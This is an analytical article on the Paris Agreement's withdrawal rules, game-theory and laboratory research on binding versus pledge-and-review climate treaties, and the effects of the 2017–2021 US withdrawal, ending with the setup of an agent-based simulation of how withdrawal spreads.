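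The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The threshold of 55 percent of global emissions applied only to entry into force, and nothing in the treaty ends it if the remaining members' share later falls below that level. A country therefore cannot end the agreement simply by leaving, or use the threat of ending it to extract concessions.

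Article 28 delays departures in two ways. A country cannot give notice until the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives the notice, or later if the country so chooses. The earliest possible exit is therefore four years after joining. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025) gives the dates that show how this worked for the United States:

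| | First membership | Second membership |
|---|---|---|
| In force for the United States | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
| Earliest possible notice | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| Actual notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |

The four-year minimum before a country can leave is as long as a US presidential term, but how much of the next president's term it covers depends on when the country joins. Obama joined near the end of his presidency, so his successor could not leave for almost a full term. Biden rejoined at the start of his, and the three-year bar on giving notice expired eleven months before the next inauguration, leaving only the one-year notice period.

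Neither delay compels a government to carry out its climate policy in the meantime. A country waiting to leave remains bound by the agreement, but it can still take part in decisions. Pickering and colleagues warned that such a country could obstruct the agreement's work from within. Under Article 16.2, a country that has left can attend as an observer, but only the remaining parties can make decisions under the agreement. If it is still a party to the UNFCCC, it can continue to block consensus on decisions under that treaty.

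Under Article 28.3, a country that withdraws from the UNFCCC also automatically leaves the Paris Agreement. This route could bypass the three-year bar, but the country would have to leave the parent treaty as well.

Rejoining the Paris Agreement is much quicker than leaving it. A former party that is still in the UNFCCC can rejoin thirty days after depositing a new acceptance with the UN (Article 21.3). It does not have to make up for the emissions it produced while outside, but it must submit an NDC again and wait another three years before it can give notice of withdrawal.

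## What theory and experiments say about binding and voluntary designs

Economic models suggest that a treaty can discourage members from leaving if the others would stop cutting emissions in response. But such a treaty can keep only a few members, and it may collapse if one leaves anyway. Treaties that require less of each country can keep more members. In the best-known laboratory test, reviewing people's pledges raised their pledges more clearly than their contributions. Trade penalties on non-members helped protect the ozone layer, but they would be much harder to apply to carbon.

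### A treaty of four countries

No court or world government can force a state to stay in a treaty, so the members' own interests have to hold it together. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a problem.

A simpler version of the model, in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), uses only two numbers, the cost to a country of cutting its emissions and the benefit of that cut to each country, including the one that makes it. Suppose the cost is 10 and the benefit is 3. A country that cuts alone loses 7, so without a treaty no country cuts. With a treaty, countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose together whether to cut, while outsiders do not cut.

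| Members | Payoff to each member if they cut | What the members do | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | Do not cut | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | Cut | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | Cut | 15 |

With four members, each pays 10 and receives 12, a gain of 2. If one leaves, the other three would each pay 10 and receive only 9, so they would stop paying. The country that left would then gain 0 instead of 2, so leaving would make it worse off.

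With five members, each gains 5. If one leaves, the other four still gain 2 each by continuing, and the country that left receives 12 at no cost. Each of the five would now do better by being the one to leave, so membership settles at four.

The treaty has four members whether there are ten countries or 190, because membership is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which here is 10/3, or about 3.3. If all 190 countries cut, each would gain 560. Under the treaty, the four members gain 2 each and the 186 outsiders gain 12 each.

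Barrett also found that treaties have the fewest members where cooperation is worth the most. The next table shows the results of his formula for twenty countries, again with each cut costing 10.

| Benefit of each cut to every country | Members | Total gain if all twenty cut | Share of that gain the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 40 | 85% |
| 1 | 11 | 200 | 55% |
| 3 | 4 | 1,000 | 20% |
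| 6 | 2 | 2,200 | 10% |

When each emissions cut is very valuable, even a small group of countries gains by continuing to cut after a member leaves. The group therefore cannot credibly threaten to stop, so members are tempted to leave and the treaty is limited to a few countries.

Barrett reached these results while assuming that countries keep all their treaty promises. Legal force can at best make that assumption true, but it does not give a country a reason to join.

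Because governments deal with one another for decades, they could make a stronger threat, to stop cooperating for good if anyone leaves. This threat could hold together a treaty of any size if countries were patient enough and believed it. But if one of ten members left, the other nine could still gain 17 each by continuing, so they would have good reason to renegotiate instead of carrying out the threat.

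Barrett therefore allowed only punishments that the members would still want to carry out when the time came. In this version, a country that has stopped cutting emissions must make amends by cutting alone for a period while the others pause. In a treaty of four, the others each receive 3 during the pause but would receive only 2 if everyone resumed at once, so they are willing to wait. In a treaty of five, they would each receive 5 by resuming at once, so they forgive too early for the threat to deter countries from stopping, and the limit is again four members.

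Larger coalitions are possible under other assumptions. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2020) lists models in which they form because, for example, countries can choose how long a treaty lasts or want to avoid a costly delay in reaching one. The number four is therefore much less certain than the reasoning about threats.

### When a member leaves anyway

The threat that holds the four countries together also means that one departure ends the agreement. Suppose one of them elects a government that values each cut at 1 instead of 3. Membership now costs that country 10 and brings it 4, so it leaves despite the threat. The other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop too, and no country cuts emissions.

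In Barrett's model, an outsider would then gain 2 by taking the empty place, which would revive the treaty. But this works only because all the countries in the model are the same size. No outsider could make up for the loss of a country that emits as much as the United States.

Pledge and review contains no such threat. When one country leaves, the others' targets remain in place, so the treaty does not collapse. But the country that leaves still benefits from the others' cuts, so the treaty does little to deter countries from leaving.

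This reasoning assumes that the other governments do not lower their targets of their own accord. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2017), in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, defended that assumption a few months after President Trump announced the first withdrawal. They argued that other countries' pledges reflected domestic concerns such as public opinion, air pollution, energy security and building clean-technology industries. If countries had instead made their pledges to get the United States to do more, they thought, an American exit would gravely threaten those pledges. This was a prediction, since they wrote before the withdrawal had taken effect.

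### Asking less of more countries

In Barrett's four-country example, a country either makes the full cut or does nothing. Real treaties can require smaller cuts. Countries usually make the cheapest cuts first, so halving a country's target can reduce its costs by more than half.

Suppose cutting emissions by x units costs a country x². A deep treaty in which four countries cut 10 units each reduces emissions by 40 units at a total cost of 400. A shallow treaty in which twenty countries cut 3 units each reduces them by 60 units at a total cost of 180. But if the shallow treaty attracts only ten countries, it reduces emissions by 30 units. The choice between them depends on how many countries the weaker target attracts.

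In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett found that countries often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty, one with the best targets that still keep every country in. This result relies on a somewhat weaker assumption about rationality than such models usually make. In *Modesty May Pay!* (2008), Finus and Maus likewise found that modest targets can raise participation and make a treaty more successful, although the outcome is still not the best possible.

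### Harstad's model of Kyoto and Paris

Harstad used this trade-off to compare the two climate treaties. In his model, the treaties differ in the weight, w, that a country gives to other members' interests when it sets its target. In Kyoto-style talks, each government's concessions depend on the others', and w is close to 1, so a benefit to another member counts almost as much as a benefit at home. Under pledge and review, each country sets its own target, and w is lower.

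The weight stays above zero because a country cannot be sure that the others will accept a weak pledge. Rejection would delay the agreement, so each country offers slightly more than it would like to. This describes the talks before Paris better than it describes what followed, since no party to the treaty has to approve another's new NDC.

The largest stable membership in the model is 1 + 2/w. The table applies Harstad's formulas, with units chosen so that each member's cut beyond what it would have made without a treaty equals w times the number of other members.

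| Weight w | Members | Extra cut by each | Total extra cut | Total after one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 | 38 |

Each member cuts as much in the large treaty as in the small one, because it gives less weight to each of the others but there are more of them. Total cuts are therefore seven times as large with 21 members as with three.

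The last column shows what a departure does. In the treaty of three, the remaining two halve their extra cuts from 2 to 1. In the treaty of 21, the remaining twenty reduce theirs only from 2 to 1.9, but the country that left loses as much from these small reductions combined as it saves by not cutting. Pledge and review can therefore deter exit in Harstad's model, but only because the others do slightly less when a member leaves. If domestic politics alone determines their targets, as Urpelainen and Van de Graaf argue, that deterrent disappears too.

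The advantage of the large treaty shrinks if some countries would join a deep treaty anyway. Harstad illustrates this with a weight of 1 for Kyoto and 1/97 for Paris. In this example, the committed countries would prefer the Kyoto design if there were 37 of them, roughly the number with targets in Kyoto's first round, but pledge and review if there were 28 or fewer. Harstad chose the Paris weight to make the formula yield 195 members, so the model's match with Paris's near-universal membership is not independent evidence for the model.

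Harstad also uses the model to explain why Kyoto's targets were legally binding and Paris's are not. Countries are less tempted to break modest pledges, so there is less need to make them legally binding.

Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, used a related model but judged Paris less favourably. Their Paris-style treaty also attracted more countries than the Kyoto-style one. But in a large set of the economies they considered, the Kyoto-style treaty left some countries better off and none worse off.

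The history of climate treaties cannot settle this disagreement. Harstad notes that Kyoto and Paris provide only two data points, and the theorists built their models already knowing how membership in each had turned out.

### Pledges and reviews in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether review changes what people do. They recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of five. Each student received five poker chips worth €0.10 each, fifteen worth €1 each, and €19 that they could not contribute.

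Each chip a player contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player also lost €20, which represented a climate catastrophe. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the risk of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. Above 50, contributing a €1 chip was therefore worth about €0.45 to the contributor and €2.25 to the group.

The players first chose a group target, then made individual pledges, then contributed chips in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

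Groups with a review tended to set higher targets and pledge more, but the effect on contributions was much less clear. Grading after the pledges or between the contributions made no statistically significant difference to contributions. When grading came at the end, contributions were 19 percent higher, which lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.112).

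The experiment had only nine or ten groups in each version, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students also played only once for money, so nobody had to face the same group again after a bad grade. Governments return to the Paris process every five years, which may give them more reason to care about their reputations. But the students could see exactly what everyone had pledged and given, whereas countries state their targets in different terms that are hard to compare.

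In the experiment, groups with even a few free riders also tended to contribute much less. Barrett and Dannenberg defined free riders as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The eleven groups that contributed at least 75 chips averaged 0.09 free riders, while the six that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66. Other players responded to free riders by giving less in the second stage, and this kind of reciprocity could make a withdrawal spread. But the experimenters did not assign free riders to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

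Pledge and review did better in a later laboratory test based on a simplified version of Harstad's game. It made groups more efficient even where the theory predicted no gain, perhaps because players could test without risk whether their partners were willing to cooperate. A government that cuts emissions does take a risk, because it bears the cost whether or not others follow.

The form of the commitment may matter as much as its legal force. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, used an experiment and game theory to compare individual commitments, as in Paris, with complex common commitments, as in Kyoto. They found that both had only limited success in promoting cooperation, and concluded that negotiating one commitment for everybody, such as a minimum carbon price, might achieve more.

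Barrett's example shows why this could work. A country that chooses only its own cut pays 10 and receives 3. If ten countries negotiate a single level for all, each still pays 10 for a higher level but receives 30, because the other nine must also do more. Each country then has a reason to favour an ambitious level. But it would still prefer the others to adopt that level without it, so a common carbon price does not remove the problem of participation.

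### Foreign criticism and domestic opinion

The Paris Agreement relies on governments wanting to avoid criticism. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested part of this mechanism in survey experiments with national samples in the United States. Foreign criticism increased support for complying with the agreement. It was more effective against a country that had partly complied than against one that had done nothing or had fully complied, though even partial compliers could reduce its effect. Shaming may therefore work better on a government that is falling behind its target than on one that has abandoned it.

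*International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) describes experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of policies to control emissions in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement, although its targets are voluntary. If membership strengthens domestic support for climate policy, withdrawal may remove some of that support.

### How far people can stand in for states

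Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that an experiment cannot predict what will happen after Paris. Researchers can, however, use one to compare the same game with and without review. The difference between the two versions is therefore more informative than the average contribution, which depends on the stakes and on who took part.

Even the difference observed in experiments with students may not carry over to governments. A student risks a few euros, decides alone and answers to nobody. A government has to satisfy voters and industries, and the people who make a pledge may be out of office when it falls due. Officials may also feel less of the resentment that leads a player to stop contributing. Harstad leaves such motives out of his models partly because they are harder to observe in international policymaking than in daily life.

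Survey respondents suit their role better, because voters do influence governments. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey, and a government can ignore a change in opinion if its own supporters do not share it. American samples are also weak evidence of how foreign criticism would affect opinion in China, India or Saudi Arabia.

### The Montreal Protocol and trade penalties

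These results don't rule out a binding treaty that gives countries a strong reason to join. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It banned trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty and threatened to restrict trade in products made with them. Nearly every country joined. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* credits the trade measures with deterring countries from staying out. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members threatened to restrict its trade, and the threat worked.

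A trade penalty can deter exit without making the treaty depend on every member. Suppose that in a world of ten countries a cut again costs 10 and benefits everyone by 3, but each member also restricts trade with outsiders, at a cost of 2 to each outsider. Before counting trade, a country loses 7 by joining if its choice doesn't affect whether the others cut. With three other members, it would lose only 6 in trade by staying out, so it doesn't join. With four, it would lose 8, so it joins, and the remaining countries follow.

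Once all ten are members, a country that leaves saves 7 but loses 18 in trade. If it leaves anyway, each of the other nine would save 7 but lose 16 by leaving too, so they stay. Barrett's treaty of four would have collapsed after such a departure.

This example ignores what the restrictions cost the countries that impose them. In the ozone case, those countries also gained from the restrictions, because without them production of the chemicals could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The underlying problem was also easier. According to Barrett, banning the chemicals was so beneficial relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if no others did. Richer members also helped developing countries pay for compliance, which made the threat of sanctions easier to defend as fair.

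Nordhaus has proposed a similar approach to climate change. *Earth stewardship* describes it as a climate agreement whose members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders could not get.

This is much harder for carbon, because producing almost anything causes emissions. Barrett argued in 1999 that it was virtually impossible to calculate the emissions from producing every traded good, and that broad restrictions might endanger the world trading system. The first objection is weaker now that the European Union has introduced a carbon charge on imports of some basic materials, including steel and cement. But emissions from these materials are much simpler to assess than those from cars or computers.

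Governments would also have to agree to the penalties. In Paris they insisted that even the compliance committee be non-punitive, so few of them seem likely to accept sanctions on a large part of their trade. Punishing the United States would be particularly costly because its trading partners would lose business with one of the world's largest markets. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack both credibility and legitimacy.

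Linking climate to trade can also put existing cooperation at risk. In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) found that the link could help or hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the public good. Even in theory, linking the two at best allows several possible outcomes, with no reliable way to reach the good one.

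Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump*, used a computer model of 168 countries to examine how climate clubs might fare without the United States. Each member had to spend at least 1 percent of its GDP on cutting emissions, and in return could receive benefits such as better access to the other members' markets. When market access was the only incentive, the clubs covered, on average, a share of world emissions only 5 percentage points smaller if the United States refused to join under any circumstances than if it was willing to join when it would benefit.

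A club founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa could eventually include every country if the benefits were high and the United States was willing to join. If the United States refused, the club attracted no countries beyond its founders, a loss of about 60 points. Losses that large were rare. Clubs without the United States could survive if other major emitters led them, but they seldom covered more than half of world emissions.

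Barrett would prefer to divide the problem into separate agreements for individual gases and industries, so that each can have penalties or incentives that suit it. In 2016 Barrett and Dannenberg recommended one such step, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to limit hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration and air conditioning. Governments adopted the amendment that October.

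## The first US withdrawal, 2017–2021

On 1 June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The country remained a party for another 41 months, then spent only 107 days outside the agreement. No other country left. In the next round of pledges the European Union promised much more than before, Australia repeated its old target and Brazil weakened its own. The United States also did not pay two-thirds of its $3 billion pledge to the UN's main climate fund.

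### A long wait and a short absence

American policy began to change before the announcement. In March 2017 Trump ordered officials to undo the Clean Power Plan, the centrepiece of Obama's climate strategy. The plan aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions from power plants to 32 percent below the 2005 level by 2030, but the Supreme Court had already suspended it while opponents challenged it. In July the United States told the G20, a forum of 19 large economies and the European Union, that it would immediately stop carrying out its NDC.

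Leaving the treaty took much longer because of its two waiting periods. The United States gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day the treaty allowed it (United Nations, 2019), and the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after the presidential election that Trump lost.

President Biden filed a new acceptance on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, and it took effect on 19 February. The United States was therefore outside the agreement for 107 days, 77 before the inauguration and the 30 that the treaty requires for rejoining. Trump and Biden had each acted as early as they could. Because the pandemic had pushed the 2020 COP back to November 2021, the United States did not miss an annual conference as a party.

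*UN hails 'day of hope' as US officially rejoins Paris climate accord* (UN News, 2021) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the country back after four years of "the absence of a key player". Four years of absence fairly describes American policy, but not the country's legal status. Bordoff (2017), an energy policy specialist, argued that Trump's domestic plans would have curtailed climate action even if the country had stayed in, but he still thought that leaving would weaken American leadership and make it harder to get other countries to do more.

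On the day the United States rejoined, Blinken (2021) said in *The United States Officially Rejoins the Paris Agreement* that climate diplomacy could "never again" be an add-on to American foreign policy. As Biden's secretary of state, he could speak only for that administration.

### Forecasts made in 2017

Just before the announcement, Kemp, then a climate policy researcher at the Australian National University, argued in *Better out than in* that a hostile United States could do more damage inside the agreement than outside it. Kemp thought the country would probably miss its target either way, so keeping it in the treaty would do little for its emissions. As a party, however, it could obstruct the negotiations and set a worse example. Kemp thought other countries might be more likely to backslide if a large member stayed and openly ignored its pledge (Bangor Daily News, *Here's why some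 experts say Trump is right to pull US out*, 2017).

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf worried more about the loss of US money than about other countries' targets. They expected other countries to keep their NDCs, which reflected domestic concerns, and noted that the cost of solar power had fallen by more than 60 percent between 2009 and 2016. But many developing countries had made part of their pledges conditional on foreign aid. If the United States stopped paying, these countries might conclude that rich countries were untrustworthy and promise less in later rounds.

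Pickering and colleagues compared the withdrawal with the American refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol. They expected less damage this time, partly because the US share of world carbon dioxide emissions had fallen from 22 percent in 1997 to 14 percent in 2015. They also expected a different kind of damage. A reluctant government had no strong reason to leave the Paris Agreement, because membership demanded little and helped its reputation, but it could miss its target and pledge less next time.

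Pickering and colleagues used the legal scholar Laurence Helfer's count of withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 to gauge the risk that other countries would leave too. Only 3.5 percent of the treaties had lost any member, but those treaties had lost an average of eight. Pickering and colleagues took this as a warning that one withdrawal could lead to others.

The average is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems to come from dividing Helfer's count of 1,547 withdrawals by the 191 treaties that had lost a member. But that count includes departures from treaties concluded before 1945, while the 191 treaties are all more recent, so the true average is probably lower. Some withdrawals were routine, as when a state left an old labour convention because it had ratified the revised version. Several states can also leave an outdated treaty for the same reason without one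 following another.

In Duck of Minerva's *Duck Forum on Paris Withdrawal* (2017), a collection of scholars' comments on the announcement, the political scientist Thomas Hale called the US withdrawal a "massive natural experiment". Other governments had made their pledges expecting the United States to fulfil its own, and researchers could now see whether those governments would keep cooperating without it. Hale expected almost all of them to carry out their existing pledges, but he was unsure whether they would promise more in 2020.

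### Nobody followed

At the Hamburg summit in July 2017, the other 19 members of the G20 declared the Paris Agreement "irreversible". Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had reportedly been reconsidering their commitment, but both joined the declaration. The United States did not support the accompanying climate action plan, according to UNFCCC's *G20 Leaders Says Paris Agreement is Irreversible* (2017).

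The declaration required very little of the 19. As the summit ended, President Erdoğan of Turkey, one of the 19, suggested that his country might not ratify the Paris Agreement, citing American cuts to climate aid. Russia, also among the 19, had not ratified it either.

Russia joined in October 2019, a few weeks before the United States gave notice. The agreement was already in force, so Russia had no veto to trade for concessions, unlike under Kyoto.

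Turkey did not ratify the Paris Agreement until October 2021, after the United States had returned. The US withdrawal may have prolonged the delay, but Turkey had already objected to being listed as a developed country under the UNFCCC. That listing kept it from receiving money from the Green Climate Fund, a UN fund for climate projects in developing countries.

Syria and Nicaragua, which were outside the agreement when Trump announced the withdrawal, joined within months. The number of parties rose from just over 170 in November 2017 to 187 two years later. The United States did not build a rival forum comparable to the one it had led during the Kyoto years. In late 2017 it was planning an international alliance to promote coal, but Pickering and colleagues, writing for the research network Climate Strategies, correctly doubted that the alliance would do as much harm as the earlier forum.

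European officials briefly raised the possibility of a trade penalty. In February 2018 the European Commission announced that the European Union would not sign trade agreements with countries that had not ratified the Paris Agreement, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. But in April 2019 EU governments approved talks with the United States on industrial tariffs, over France's objection. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf had warned that carbon tariffs could start a trade war, citing a modelling study in which China was better off letting the United States defect than fighting a trade war.

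### A hostile member at the table

Because the exit took so long, the years after the announcement were a partial test of Kemp's fear. The United States was hostile to the agreement but still had a seat in its negotiations during an unusually important period. Governments had given themselves until the end of 2018 to write the "rulebook", the detailed rules for reporting emissions, reviewing progress and preparing later pledges. The United States could have blocked these rules, since they had to be adopted by consensus. Hale worried instead about losing the support of American negotiators, who had often pushed for strict reporting rules, because reluctant countries would then be harder to win over.

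The early signs were better than Kemp had feared. At the November 2017 conference, according to Climate Strategies, the career diplomats on the American team kept a low profile and were not especially obstructive, while a White House adviser praised coal at a side event. In December 2018, at Katowice in Poland, governments agreed on most of the rulebook, including the rules for reporting and review. The United States joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait there in refusing to "welcome" a major scientific report on 1.5 °C of warming, but it did not block the rules. Governments settled the main unfinished part, on international carbon markets, in Glasgow in 2021.

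This shows only that a departing member with a veto can choose not to use it. It does not refute Kemp, who was comparing a United States that left with a hostile one that intended to stay. A government about to leave has less reason to fight over rules that will soon stop applying to it. Had Trump chosen to stay and demand better terms, his administration might have instructed its negotiators to hold up the rulebook until they got them.

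### The unpaid pledge

Under Obama, the United States had promised $3 billion of the $10.3 billion that governments initially pledged to the Green Climate Fund. It paid $1 billion before Trump took office. His administration refused to pay the remaining $2 billion, which Urpelainen and Van de Graaf put at about 20 percent of the fund's budget at the time. This part of their forecast was unlikely to be wrong, since Trump had already announced the decision.

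Their broader concern was that other countries would also pay less. In 2018 Australia's government did say it would give the fund no more money. But at the fund's next pledging conference, in October 2019, governments promised about $9.8 billion without any contribution from the United States or Australia, up from the $7.3 billion that countries other than the United States had pledged in the first round. The $2.5 billion increase was larger than the sum the United States had left unpaid, although it came later and covered a new period.

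Other donors covered smaller gaps. Canada raised its contribution to the UN's climate science panel to make up for lost American funding. The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg pledged $15 million to replace American money for the UNFCCC.

Developed countries nevertheless missed their larger goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD later put the 2020 total at $83.3 billion, about $17 billion short. Even if the United States had paid all of its unpaid $2 billion in 2020, it would have closed only about an eighth of the gap. Before the withdrawal, it had been providing about $2.7 billion a year in climate finance of all kinds, roughly as much as Germany and a third as much as Japan. The shortfall was therefore a wider failure by rich countries, to which the American retreat contributed.

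The loss of trust that Urpelainen and Van de Graaf predicted is harder to measure. At the November 2017 conference, developing countries added the American decision to their other reasons for doubting that rich countries would keep their word. No one can tell how much more they would have pledged if the money had arrived.

### The pledges of 2020 and 2021

Governments were due to submit new or updated NDCs in 2020, but many were late because of the pandemic. By the end of the Glasgow conference in November 2021, 151 countries, including the United States, had filed new plans. The UN calculated that these plans put the world on course for 2.5 °C of warming by 2100. The UNFCCC had estimated about 2.7 °C for the first plans, though the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

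These totals hide large differences between countries:

| Party | First NDC | Update of 2020–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | At least 40% below 1990 by 2030 | At least 55% below 1990 by 2030 | Much stronger |
| United States | 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | 50–52% below 2005 by 2030 | Much stronger |
| China | Emissions peak around 2030; 60–65% less carbon dioxide per unit of GDP than in 2005 | Peak before 2030; more than 65% less per unit of GDP | Slightly stronger |
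| Australia | 26–28% below 2005 by 2030 | The same | None |
| Brazil | 43% below 2005 by 2030 | The same percentage, with higher estimated emissions for 2005 | Weaker |

In June 2017 the European Union refused to raise its target to make up for the US withdrawal. The new target it adopted in December 2020, while the United States was outside the agreement, went well beyond what any of the countries that stayed in Kyoto had done after the United States rejected that protocol. But the EU adopted it as part of a wider programme to reach net zero emissions by 2050, not to compensate for the US absence.

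China, too, acted before it could know whether the United States would return. In September 2020, six weeks before the American election, it set a goal of carbon neutrality before 2060. Japan and South Korea announced goals for 2050 the following month. According to UNFCCC's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* (2021), countries producing half of the world's carbon pollution had committed to carbon neutrality before Biden took office. Such promises are easy to make, because the leaders who make them will be out of power when they fall due, but they show that these governments did not wait for the United States to return before setting long-term goals.

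Australia and Brazil fit the forecast by Pickering and colleagues almost exactly. In 2017 a few conservative members of Australia's parliament wanted the country to review its membership of the agreement, but the government said it would stay. A year later, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull dropped a plan to write the emissions target for electricity into law, and his party replaced him within days. His successor kept Australia in the agreement and did not change its target.

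Jair Bolsonaro threatened to take Brazil out of the Paris Agreement during his 2018 presidential campaign but kept it in after he won. In December 2020 his government repeated Brazil's pledge to cut emissions to 43 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. Since first making that pledge, however, Brazil had raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. The same percentage now allowed emissions of about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion, an increase of a third. The agreement had no penalty for weakening a pledge in this way.

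The American withdrawal may not have caused either decision. Australia had repealed its carbon price in 2014, while Obama was president, and in 2017 its emissions were already on course to exceed its target. Bolsonaro had his own political reasons to resist limits on deforestation. The American example made both decisions easier to defend, but domestic politics is enough to explain them. The treaty's flexibility mattered in either case, because a hostile government could get most of what it wanted without leaving.

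### States, cities and companies

On the day of Trump's announcement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance and committed their states to the national target of a 26–28 percent cut in emissions. By July 2019 its members included 24 states and Puerto Rico. Mayors, university presidents and hundreds of businesses joined a parallel campaign called "We Are Still In". When the administration gave formal notice of withdrawal, *Michael R. Bloomberg Statement on President Trump's Formal Withdrawal* (America's Pledge, 2019) referred to thousands of cities, states, businesses and organisations working towards the national goals.

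Some of this support became policy. Twenty-five governors reported in November 2019 that their states had adopted or strengthened 29 emission targets since the announcement. Pickering and colleagues thought such efforts could soften the signal the withdrawal sent by showing other governments that much of the country still backed the agreement.

But these pledges could not replace a national one. The alliance's 2023 members, a group broadly similar to the earlier one, produced 42 percent of the country's carbon dioxide emissions in 2020. If states with that share cut their emissions by 28 percent while the others held theirs steady, national emissions would fall by only about 12 percent. The states that joined tended to be richer and less dependent on fossil fuels, so the largest remaining cuts were often available in states that had not joined.

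The federal government also limited what the states could do. In September 2019 the Trump administration revoked California's authority to set stricter standards for vehicle emissions. The next month it sued the state over its joint carbon market with Quebec. Governors could also leave the alliance as easily as a president could leave the Paris Agreement. Montana withdrew in 2021 and Virginia in 2022, both after electing Republican governors.

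### How much 107 days can show

The first withdrawal is good evidence against a rapid collapse. For more than three years, other governments knew that the United States had abandoned its target and meant to leave. They had time to announce their own exits, but none left. They also kept negotiating and finished most of the rulebook.

The first withdrawal is much weaker evidence about ambition, because governments set targets for a decade or more and had good reason to expect the United States back. Biden had promised to rejoin on his first day in office. Suppose a country would pledge a 50 percent cut if it were sure the United States would take part throughout the decade, and a 40 percent cut if it were sure the United States would not. If it thinks the chance of American participation is 80 percent, it might pledge 48 percent. Its pledge would then drop by only 2 points, although a permanent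 withdrawal would have caused a drop of 10.

Hale's natural experiment also lacked a control group. The United States dismantled its climate policies and announced its exit within a few months, and Pickering and colleagues warned that their effects would be hard to separate. The pandemic then reduced emissions and disrupted diplomacy. American emissions in 2020 were about a fifth below the 2005 level, enough to meet the 17 percent cut that Obama had pledged after Copenhagen, but much of the drop came from that year's shutdowns.

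The scholars in the Duck of Minerva forum generally expected the agreement to survive. The forum's introduction added that the agreement could get through four years without the United States, but that eight years of a hostile administration would be a more serious challenge. The 2020 election ended the first absence before anyone could test the eight-year prediction.

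## A simulation of how withdrawal spreads through other countries' pledges

We can't observe what would have happened after 2017 if the United States had stayed committed to its target, but a simulation can compare the same imaginary world with and without an American retreat. In *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020), Sælen, Hovi and colleagues found that a retreat does limited damage if governments ignore one another's efforts, but large and growing damage if they match them. Later studies suggest that governments and voters do respond to effort abroad, but the evidence that they respond to a retreat is weaker.

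### How the model works

The simulation is an agent-based model, a computer program in which many actors follow fixed rules and react to one another. It has 162 actors, one of which is the European Union. Each starts with its actual emissions in 2015 and a willingness to cut them that the researchers derived from its first NDC. The program then repeats a simplified Paris cycle:

- Every five years, each actor pledges a cut. A pledge made in 2025 covers 2031–2035.
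- Each year, an actor either delivers that year's part of its pledge or, with some probability, fails and makes no cut.
- Every two years, a review checks whether each actor kept its promise. The result changes the actor's credibility, a number from 0 to 1 by which the others discount its next pledge.
- Every five years, a global stocktake adds up what the actors have cut. They discount this total too if they do not fully trust it.

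Credibility starts at zero, so promises count for nothing until a review has confirmed some action. If governments put 80 percent confidence in the reviews, a country that keeps every promise has a credibility of 0.4 after its first review, 0.6 after the second and 0.7 after the third, approaching 0.8 over time.

A country's pledge is what it would cut anyway, plus its reciprocity multiplied by the average of two things: what the others credibly promise and what they have recently delivered. In symbols:

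P = W + R × (A + B) / 2

P is a country's pledge and W is its own willingness to cut emissions, both in percentage points of its 2020 emissions. R is reciprocity, which ranges from 0 to 1. A is the average of the other countries' pledges, weighted by their emissions and discounted for credibility. B is the average of their cuts over the previous five years, also weighted by emissions and discounted for doubts about the stocktake. Since each pledge depends on all the others, the actors keep revising their pledges until none wants to change its own.

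The researchers compared three cases. In the first, the United States never withdraws. In the second, it starts cutting emissions in 2025 instead of 2021, after one Trump term. In the third, it starts in 2031, after two consecutive terms. In both withdrawal cases, it then returns to the level of ambition in Obama's pledge.

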